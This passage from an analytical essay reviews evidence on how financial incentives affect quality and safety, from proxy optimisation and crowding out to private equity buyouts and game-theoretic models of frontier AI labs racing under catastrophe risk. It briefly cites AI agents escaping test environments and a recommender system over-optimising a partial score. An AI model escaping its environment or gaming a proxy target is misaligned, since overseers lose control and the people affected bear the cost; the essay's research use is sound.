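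One of their examples is a service that recommends posts and videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, but attention and screen space are limited, so their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, diversity and the quality of engagement are harder and more expensive to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer tells the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

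Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The system's score counts only revenue and engagement. Raising them does some good at first, because they are in short supply. The total value peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. But the score is then only 10 and can still go higher, so the system continues. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The score and the total value are then both about 14.1, which leaves the total value lower than at the start.

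The general theorem is harsher, because in it the neglected qualities can fall far below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the designer can end up worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever incomplete set of qualities the score includes. The result depends on several assumptions:

- Resources are limited, so the system cannot keep improving one quality for ever without reducing another.
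- Trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile. Moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one quality missing from the score can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.
- The score always rises when a quality it includes improves, the designer never changes it, and the system pushes it as high as it can go.

The last assumption is the easiest to dispute, since real companies revise their targets all the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who keeps updating the score to cover the qualities that matter most at that moment. Each small step then does good, provided the system never wastes resources, doesn't change things faster than people can react, and doesn't stop them from changing the score. Another solution is to forbid the system from affecting anything outside the score, but that is hard when nobody can list everything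 that matters.

Money can make those revisions less likely. In the example, the designer should change the score when the total reaches 20. But revenue is still rising at that point, from 5 towards 7.1, so a company that depends on advertising has a financial reason to keep the score as it is. The theorem explains how a target that worked well for years could start to do harm without anyone changing it, but it doesn't show that any particular company would keep such a target.

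### When payment changes people's reasons

Crowding out happens when a payment or fine weakens a person's moral or social reasons for acting well. It is easy to confuse with the multitask problem, in which a bonus for speed, for example, makes a worker faster but less careful. That worker has no reason to keep neglecting care once the bonus ends. With crowding out, the payment can reduce the behaviour it rewards, and the damage may last after the payment stops.

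The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when they were late. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for parents more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine.

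The six centres that introduced a fine averaged 8 late collections a week before it, about 16 while it was in force and nearly 19 after it ended. In the four centres without a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and could not tell which was right. The fine may have crowded out parents' guilt about imposing on a teacher's kindness by turning the extra time into a service they could buy. Or selfish parents may have worried that the centre would eventually do something serious, such as expelling the child, and then taken the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen.

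A French town had the opposite result. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in January 2013, and late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and stressed the burden on staff rather than the cost. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child in extreme cases, so parents couldn't conclude that a small payment was the worst that could happen. The study has weaknesses, because it compares one year with the next in a single town, where lateness was already much rarer than in Haifa.

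Other experiments suggest that small payments are the riskiest. Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer questions from an intelligence test. Those offered an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered only the fee. *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024) found the same pattern among students collecting for charity, who raised less for low pay than for none. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the contracts had ended.

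Reviews of the evidence are less alarming. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* notes that early studies often found that payments crowded out people's own motivation, but that payments for good behaviour succeed in many cases. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) combined experiments with 2,894 people who use natural resources such as land. Payments increased conservation on average, and after they stopped, people did not conserve less than they had before the payments began. A broader meta-analysis by Irsova found that financial incentives had almost no average effect on performance in field experiments, after correcting for journals' preference for striking results. This is evidence against both the general claim that payments damage motivation and the standard assumption that they reliably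 make people work harder.

Crowding out could therefore happen among an AI company's staff, but it shouldn't be assumed. The clearest cases involve payments of a few dollars or less, whereas shares in a frontier company can be worth a fortune. Sums that large could change behaviour without weakening anyone's conscience, by making it expensive to act on.

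## Quality and safety when owners' incentives changed in other industries

Private equity is one of the best-studied tests of how stronger financial incentives affect quality and safety. A private equity firm raises a fund from investors to buy whole companies, usually adding a lot of borrowed money that the acquired company must repay. The fund typically sells each company after three to seven years, and the fund's managers keep about 20% of the gain in value. Other owners may be content with a small, steady profit, but a buyout seldom succeeds unless the business changes.

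Researchers have found that buyouts were followed by more deaths in nursing homes, but also by cleaner restaurants and fewer workplace injuries. Hart and colleagues' theory is consistent with both, since it predicts that private owners will cut costs but doesn't predict whether quality will suffer.

Funds choose which companies to buy, so a simple comparison between their companies and others can mislead. Most studies therefore compare how the two groups change over time. If injuries fall from 10 to 7 at acquired factories and from 10 to 9 at similar ones, the estimated effect of the buyout is a fall of 2. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the buyout.

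### Nursing homes and hospitals

In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2021), Gupta, Howell and colleagues studied 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2004 and 2015. They compared these with other for-profit homes, using the records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. About one in six patients died during their stay or in the 90 days after it.

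In a comparison of changes, the death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2%, after a buyout. But the acquired homes had also begun to take healthier patients, so this figure probably understates the harm.

The researchers dealt with this by using where patients lived. People tend to pick a nearby nursing home, and how far they live from a private equity home has little to do with how ill they are. Living five miles closer to one, relative to the nearest alternative, raised a patient's chance of going there by 2.6 percentage points. If going there adds 2 points to the risk of death, the death rate among patients who live closer should be about 0.05 points higher (2.6% of 2 points). From small differences like this, Gupta and colleagues estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 points, an increase of 11%, which they calculated meant about 22,500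 extra deaths over twelve years. An earlier version of the study, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase and 20,150 extra deaths.

The main reason to doubt this result is that the funds may have bought homes that were about to get worse anyway. Two checks count against that. Death rates at these homes were not rising faster than elsewhere before the buyouts, and when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the buyouts had happened earlier, they found little or no effect.

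The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. For the average patient, the estimated increase in the death rate is 2.3 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points either way. Staff cuts explain only a small part of the increase. Hours worked by less-qualified nursing staff fell by about 3%, which earlier research suggests would raise the death rate by only 0.25 points. Gupta and colleagues also cite two studies in which private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

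Hospitals show a similar pattern for injuries and infections but not for deaths. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals that they had not. It covered about 4.8 million Medicare stays, from up to three years before each purchase to three years after. Harm to patients in hospital, such as falls and infections, rose by 25.4% relative to the comparison hospitals. Such harm is rare, so this amounts to 4.6 extra cases per 10,000 stays (plausible range 2.0 to 7.2).

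Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes placed in large veins) rose by 38% at the acquired hospitals, even though those hospitals placed 16% fewer lines. Infections after surgery doubled, but there were too few operations to rule out chance.

Deaths in the acquired hospitals fell slightly, but 30 days after discharge there was no clear difference. The hospitals had begun to admit slightly younger patients and transfer more of them elsewhere, which could explain the drop in deaths. Kannan and colleagues had no equivalent of the distance test and say their results do not prove that the purchases caused the harm. But a healthier mix of patients should have had fewer falls and infections, so this bias would make the 25% figure too low.

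### Restaurants and industrial workplaces

Restaurant chains are unusually useful for studying the effects of a change in ownership, because many own some branches and license others to franchisees. All the branches have the same name and menu, but a chain's new owner can give orders only in the branches the chain owns. In *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, Bernstein and Sheen (2014) used this difference to study 94 chains, with about 3,700 restaurants in Florida, that private equity firms bought between 2002 and 2012.

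After restaurant chains were bought out, state inspectors found fewer health violations. The improvement was mainly in the most dangerous violations, such as keeping food at the wrong temperature, and it grew over five years. It was concentrated in restaurants that the chains owned directly rather than franchised, which suggests that the new owners caused it. They achieved it with slightly fewer staff and lower menu prices. Chains don't decide at random which restaurants to own, but directly owned and franchised restaurants had followed similar trends before the buyouts. Franchisees near a directly owned restaurant later improved too, probably because of competition, so the comparison may understate the benefit.

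Workplace injuries also fell after buyouts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched 13,452 workplaces to 244 publicly traded companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 workers, or 11% to 15%, compared with workplaces of similar size in the same industry. The fall appeared in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

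The new owners could have produced such a fall by discouraging workers from reporting injuries or by cutting dangerous jobs. But surprise government inspections also found fewer violations, and the job cuts were concentrated in the safer workplaces. Executives interviewed for the study credited closer monitoring and a focus on the company's main business. The funds may still have picked companies that were about to become safer. An earlier version of the study (2018) found no decline at companies that were already private before the buyout, so the benefit may have come from leaving the stock market.

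### Tight budgets, earnings targets and high prices

A company that runs short of money has a reason to cut spending on safety, because the saving is immediate and any accident may be years away. Cohn and Wardlaw tested this in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), using data on 2,251 listed American companies from 2002 to 2009. About 4% of their workers were injured each year. When a company's debt rose by an amount equal to 22% of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were about 5.6% higher the next year. Future debt did not predict current injuries, which makes it less likely that accidents were pushing companies into debt, but bad management could have caused both the debt and the injuries.

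Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 the United States let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at the time.
- Large swings in the price of oil changed how much cash oil companies had for their other businesses.

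In each case, injuries at the affected workplaces fell relative to similar ones when cash rose, and rose when cash fell. The tax windfall averaged about 4% of a company's assets and was associated with about 2.4% fewer injuries. For a much larger change in cash flow, about 15% of assets, the three estimates of the change in injuries range from 8.4% to 11.9%.

None of the three tests is conclusive alone. The workplaces hit by the credit freeze were already following a different trend from the rest, and the oil test had only 150 affected workplaces, at 19 companies. But a rival explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events.

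Even a company with enough money can be under pressure to meet stock market analysts' profit forecasts, because investors may punish it for falling short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at companies that met or just beat the forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. According to OHS Insider, about one in 24 workers was injured at the companies that met or just beat the forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, in data for 2002 to 2011.

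The extra injuries coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending, which is consistent with managers straining to meet the forecast. This is only a correlation, since a company can have an exceptionally busy year for other reasons. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel add that managers may not realise how pushing for more output can injure people. If so, they could cause injuries without deciding to trade safety for profit.

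Researchers disagree about how analysts affect workplace safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, and suggested that analysts act as outside monitors. Analysts could both create pressure through their forecasts and discourage carelessness through their scrutiny. But Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell more after buyouts at companies that many analysts had followed, which suggests that those companies had been under harmful pressure.

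Higher revenue can also make work more dangerous. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that rising world metal prices substantially increased injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines. Higher prices make it more expensive to stop work. Suppose safety checks stop a mine for an hour a day, and the lost metal is worth $1,000. If the price doubles, the same checks cost $2,000. Extra cash that came without a higher price reduced injuries, as it did in Cohn and Wardlaw's tests. Such cash can pay for precautions without making stoppages more expensive.

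### Why buyouts helped in some industries and hurt in others

Two industries improved after these buyouts and two got worse, perhaps because owners lose money from poor quality in some industries but not in others. Debt and a plan to sell within a few years are less promising explanations because both are normal in all these buyouts.

| Setting | After the buyout | Who can judge quality? | Does poor quality cost the owner money? |
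|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing homes | More deaths | Patients and families, with difficulty | Very little, because daily fees ignore quality |
| Hospitals | More falls and infections | Patients, with difficulty | Somewhat, through Medicare penalties |
| Restaurants | Fewer health violations | Diners, in part | Yes, if diners stop coming |
| Industrial workplaces | Fewer injuries | Workers, in part | Yes, through wages and lost production |

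Diners can't see most of a restaurant's kitchen, but they seem to notice some sign of poor hygiene. Bernstein and Sheen found that chains with four more critical violations per inspection had Yelp ratings about a tenth of a star lower. Restaurants whose hygiene worsened were also more likely to close.

Nursing home patients, however, hardly respond to published quality ratings. Admissions to the acquired homes rose by 3.3% even though their ratings fell. Competition may still help. In a study by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta, cited by Gupta and colleagues, private equity firms increased nurse staffing where many homes competed and reduced it where few did.

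The way nursing homes are paid made the problem worse. Medicare paid about $515 a day regardless of quality, while an extra day of care cost about $160 on average, so each additional day brought in roughly $350 more than it cost. After private equity buyouts, homes extended very short stays. Yannelis, one of the researchers, argued in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that the homes had little incentive even to keep patients alive.

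Ratings fell only at homes that got an above-median share of their revenue from Medicare. This is better evidence than the contrast with restaurants, because it compares nursing homes with each other. The homes that relied more on Medicare could still have differed in other ways.

Employers pay for some of the harm to their workers, because workers may demand higher wages for dangerous jobs and injured workers can't work while they recover. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated, using several rough assumptions, that each injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000. A new owner could therefore profit from preventing injuries, particularly if the previous managers had neglected safety to improve the next quarter's results.

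Debt seems to reduce the benefits of buyouts and worsen the harms. Injuries fell less after buyouts that involved more borrowing, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the companies. Staffing and ratings fell more at nursing homes that owed more before the buyout. Interest payments at the acquired homes more than tripled, and rents rose by 77%, partly because new owners often sold the buildings, which the homes then had to rent.

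The private equity firm Carlyle bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later it sold the chain's property for $6.1 billion. The chain eventually could not pay its rent and interest and entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2018. Lenders can have a similar effect without a buyout. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the conditions of their loans and creditors gained more control.

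There is less evidence that the length of ownership matters. Nursing homes bought by older funds, which have less time left to return money to their investors, did not do clearly worse than those bought by newer funds. But all the funds planned to sell fairly soon, so this comparison cannot show how homes would do under owners who committed for much longer.

Inspection mainly protects what inspectors check. The acquired nursing homes cut the hours of less-qualified staff but increased those of registered nurses by about 10%. Gupta and colleagues suggest this may be because Medicare's rules specify how many hours registered nurses must be present. Penalties can also be too weak. Medicare reduced payments to hospitals that performed badly on falls and infections, but the acquired hospitals still got worse.

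Florida's restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced about twice a year, check 58 practices and can close a restaurant. Their inspections gave the new owners a clear measure of hygiene and a reason to improve it. Inspection alone can't explain the improvement, because restaurants that weren't bought faced the same inspectors.

Owners who know an industry are better at finding profit in it, which helps customers only if serving them well is profitable. In the published version of their study (2016), Bernstein and Sheen found that restaurants improved most clearly when the private equity partners had experience in the industry. In nursing homes, however, funds that specialised in health care were responsible for the falls in ratings and staffing.

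### What carries over to AI companies

An AI company with strong incentives and good managers should therefore get better at whatever its customers can see and will pay for, such as writing code that works. The same skill could harm outsiders if precautions cost money. Hospitals and nursing homes are a warning, because their new owners' business experience did not make up for patients' difficulty in judging care.

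The evidence on cash also applies to AI companies. A company that is losing money may cut safety work that brings in no revenue, while one with plenty of cash can afford to keep it. But the stronger the demand for a company's models, the more sales it loses by delaying a release for a month to do more testing. Raising money and earning money could therefore have different effects on safety, as cash and prices did in the mines.

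Buyouts are a poor match for how frontier AI companies raise money. A private equity fund normally takes control of the company it buys and leaves it with the debt, whereas Anthropic's outside investors have put cash into the company and its founders still hold most of the ordinary shareholder vote. The studies of listed companies are more relevant now that Anthropic is listed and OpenAI plans to follow. Quarterly forecasts could put pressure on both companies, but the study of earnings forecasts is among the weakest at showing cause and effect.

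Researchers could count the harm in these industries, which is the biggest difference from AI. Gupta and colleagues could detect an 11% rise in deaths because they had data on millions of patients, one in six of whom died. Suppose ten AI companies each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and commercial pressure raises that chance by the same 11%, to 1.11%. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would rise from 1 to 1.11. Nobody could detect that difference from accident records, even though the extra risk would matter a great deal.

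More common failures, such as agents escaping from a test environment, would be easier to study if every company counted them the same way. Florida's inspectors apply one list of violations to every restaurant in the state, but AI companies have no equally well-established list. The few frontier companies also all face commercial pressure, so researchers have no comparison group like the nursing homes that private equity firms did not buy.

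The restaurant study suggests a way around this, because it compared branches of the same chain. Researchers could similarly compare products within one AI company, such as a chatbot funded by advertising and a model that businesses pay for by the token. These products would also have different users, so the best evidence would come from a product whose source of revenue changed while its users stayed the same.

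## Competition to be first

Frontier AI companies compete for customers, but they also compete to be first to build a more powerful kind of system. They may think they will get only one chance at this, whereas a restaurant that loses diners this month can win them back next month. A contest like this becomes a race when being first is worth so much that each rival gives up safety for speed.

Suppose two firms are developing the same system, and each can either keep to a careful pace or speed up. Speeding up raises a firm's expected prize by 15, all of it taken from its rival. It also makes a catastrophe more likely, which lowers each firm's expected payoff by 10. The table shows the result for one firm.

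| | Rival stays careful | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays careful | 0 | −25 |
| Firm speeds up | +5 | −20 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is 5 better off if it speeds up. So both speed up, their gains from the prize cancel out, and each ends up 20 worse off than if both had stayed careful. Both firms may foresee this and still speed up.

One firm's gain in expected prize from speeding up is the other's loss, so together they gain nothing from speed. Each firm also ignores an externality, the 10 that its speed costs its rival. Both firms would stay careful if speeding up raised a firm's expected prize by only 9, or if each firm had to cover its rival's 10 as well as its own.

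### The original race model

Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, but a firm that fails to win one loses only what it spent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, added the possibility of a disaster that harms every competitor. In their model, several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

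A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but it also adds to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance when

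safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams brings the risk down to zero. So does doubling µ, because skill then matters more to the outcome and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

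The race is more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capability, because the leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows. With two teams and µ and e both set to 1, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader often has a rival close behind. This result assumes that each team chooses its safety level only once and cannot respond to what the others do.

### More competitors and more resources

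More teams usually make the race riskier in this model, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win in a larger field. But when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. If e is 0.5 and µ is 4, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

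Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to be first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

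When the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Suppose the winner would gain 100 if AGI went well, and every firm would lose 200 if it went badly. With a few careful firms and a 20% chance of disaster, the winner can expect to gain 40. With many hurried firms and a 60% chance of disaster, the winner can expect to lose 80. But a firm that lets a rival win can then expect to lose 120, so it still tries to win. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda said in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work.

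Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the same critical number of firms. Extra resources make disaster less likely when there are few firms, because they can do more safety work as well as move faster, but more likely when the number of firms is above the critical one. A very large funding round could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how many serious rivals there are and how much they stand to win or lose. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

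Adding competitors has a different effect in another model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). Its players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. Polborn worked on both models, so the results differ because the models describe the race differently.

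Reducing the number of companies would also remove some benefits of competition. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, competing firms spent more on safety because a safer chatbot won them business. A race to be first weakens precautions that slow a company down and that its customers can't see, but ordinary competition can still improve the precautions customers notice.

### How much faster rivals move

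*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three AI laboratories. It covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory always devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between research that makes its models more capable and serving customers.

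| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the research share that would be best for the three laboratories together. It delays research without halting it, because computing power doubles every six months in the model and even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. The delay makes the period safer because safety knowledge keeps building up.

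To see why the laboratories race, Gan asks how much danger a month of delay would have to remove before a laboratory accepted it. Danger here is a running total, called cumulative hazard, in which 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The amount required is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later rewards, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, this comes to about 8.3% a month, or 0.083 on the running total. Under a common rule, 0.25% would be enough. The difference comes partly from the externality, since each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, but mostly from the contest for the prize.

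It is harder to say how much of the extra risk comes from the contest, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. But if each laboratory first had to count all the danger it adds, the chance would fall to 33%, and the contest would account for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. The two-firm example has the same ambiguity, because removing either the prize or the externality would stop the race, so the race could be attributed entirely to either one.

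These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its numbers on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result, so the contest's large role follows partly from the assumption. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%. Below about 12%, impatience and the externality alone would make laboratories race at least as fast as Gan assumed. Median estimates of the risk in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure should be higher for a period of very rapid progress.

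The model also leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' payoffs, even though racing laboratories use 45% of their computing power to serve customers. Revenue could slow the race, since chips used for research don't earn money. It could also speed it up if customers moved to whichever laboratory had the best AI model at the time.

In the main version of Gan's model, adding laboratories speeds up the race. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five put in 95%, with an 81% chance. This version assumes that an extra laboratory doesn't add to the total danger at a given research share, so each one is responsible for less of it. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed danger, each may slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

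One laboratory can do little alone. If it cuts its research to the common rule's 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all three laboratories. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a convincing commitment by one firm would slow the others. In Gan's model, slight restraint by one laboratory can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps.

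Gan finds that laboratories would also reach the coordinated pace if they all published their capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In practice, companies publish late and withhold some findings, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary safety commitments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks each company for four layers of protection:

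1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they follow their makers' intentions. They also cover dangers such as biological weapons and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

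Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race. It doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company still gains as much as before by getting ahead. This conclusion follows almost directly from Gan's model, in which a company's speed depends only on rewards and dangers that the accord doesn't change. If auditors' findings delayed releases, the accord could slow companies in a way that Gan doesn't model.

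The accord could still make development safer. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit is lost because the laboratories respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

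### When rivals hold back without a rule

In the two-firm example, each firm chooses once. Real companies can watch each other and change course, so a firm thinking of speeding up has to consider how its rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, work out when the rival's expected response is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit.

Each of the two firms in the model can change its speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is ahead of safety. Once either firm's capability is ahead, a disaster may happen that permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can race, or pace themselves by slowing down so that safety keeps up.

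Whether the firms race depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race and by 4% when they keep pace with safety, and that being ahead of safety brings a constant risk of disaster. Both do better by racing if that risk is below 6% a year, the growth they would give up by pacing, and better by pacing if it is above 6%. Over an intermediate range, however, they might do either, because a firm that expects its rival to race may race too. If the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by pacing instead.

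Pacing can last because a firm that speeds up doesn't keep its lead: its rival races to catch up, and both then face more danger. Patience and faster progress in safety make pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide a new model for months can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas here a firm can use it to notice that its rival has sped up.

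Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as harm from a disaster. Two firms may therefore race when the danger to them is small, even if the danger to everyone else is large. In the model, safety also advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so they can't slow it by moving safety researchers to other work.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a larger potential catastrophe doesn't make firms more cautious. Suppose a rival is about to deploy a system that has a 20% chance of causing ruin. If ruin would mean a loss of 1,000 for each firm, a firm's expected loss is 200 whether it deploys first or waits. If ruin would mean a loss of 10,000, the expected loss is 2,000 either way. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the decision, but deploying first gives the firm a chance at the prize.

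Whether this is right depends on what would happen if one firm waited. Tan assumes that the race has already started and that the winner takes everything, so waiting only changes who causes the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that waits can make the catastrophe less likely, because its rival may wait too. The two-firm example is closer to this model, because each firm that speeds up adds danger of its own. If a firm lost 16 from that added danger instead of 10, it would no longer speed up to gain 15.

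Tan proposes making a company liable for the damage to everyone in the race, or giving the loser a share of the prize. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed society, the most extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. Tan answers that smaller accidents come from the same failures and that a company can't tell in advance how bad an accident will be, so the threat of paying for smaller ones would still make it more careful.

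### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants, who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Their main regressions cover 338 participants.

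In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models and set out its payoffs in full. A safe choice earned 1.0 if the rival also played safe and 0.6 if not, while an unsafe choice earned 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. The player ahead at the end won 100. But each unsafe choice the winner had made added to the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. In races with a maximum risk of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk. The loser kept the earnings from each round and faced no such risk.

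Participants played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general attitude to risk made no clear difference to their choices. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their attitude to risk would predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. The odds that a participant would play unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the round after a rival had done so. This is consistent with competition spreading carelessness, but the researchers had not planned the test in advance, so the test needs repeating.

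The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect of being further behind was slightly in the opposite direction.

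The setback in this game harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas in the two-firm example and the models of AI races, one competitor's speed endangers everybody. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people ignore harm to others. It also can't show that competition made people act less safely, because every participant faced a rival under the same competitive rules and no group played alone. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, so participants might have made them even without a rival.

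Pham and colleagues' version with language models adds little evidence about companies. In races with three to five players, unsafe play didn't rise or fall steadily with the number of competitors, and the pattern varied from model to model. Some models could reproduce the rules but made errors in tracking the state of the race or calculating their expected payoffs.

### Whether the conditions for a race hold

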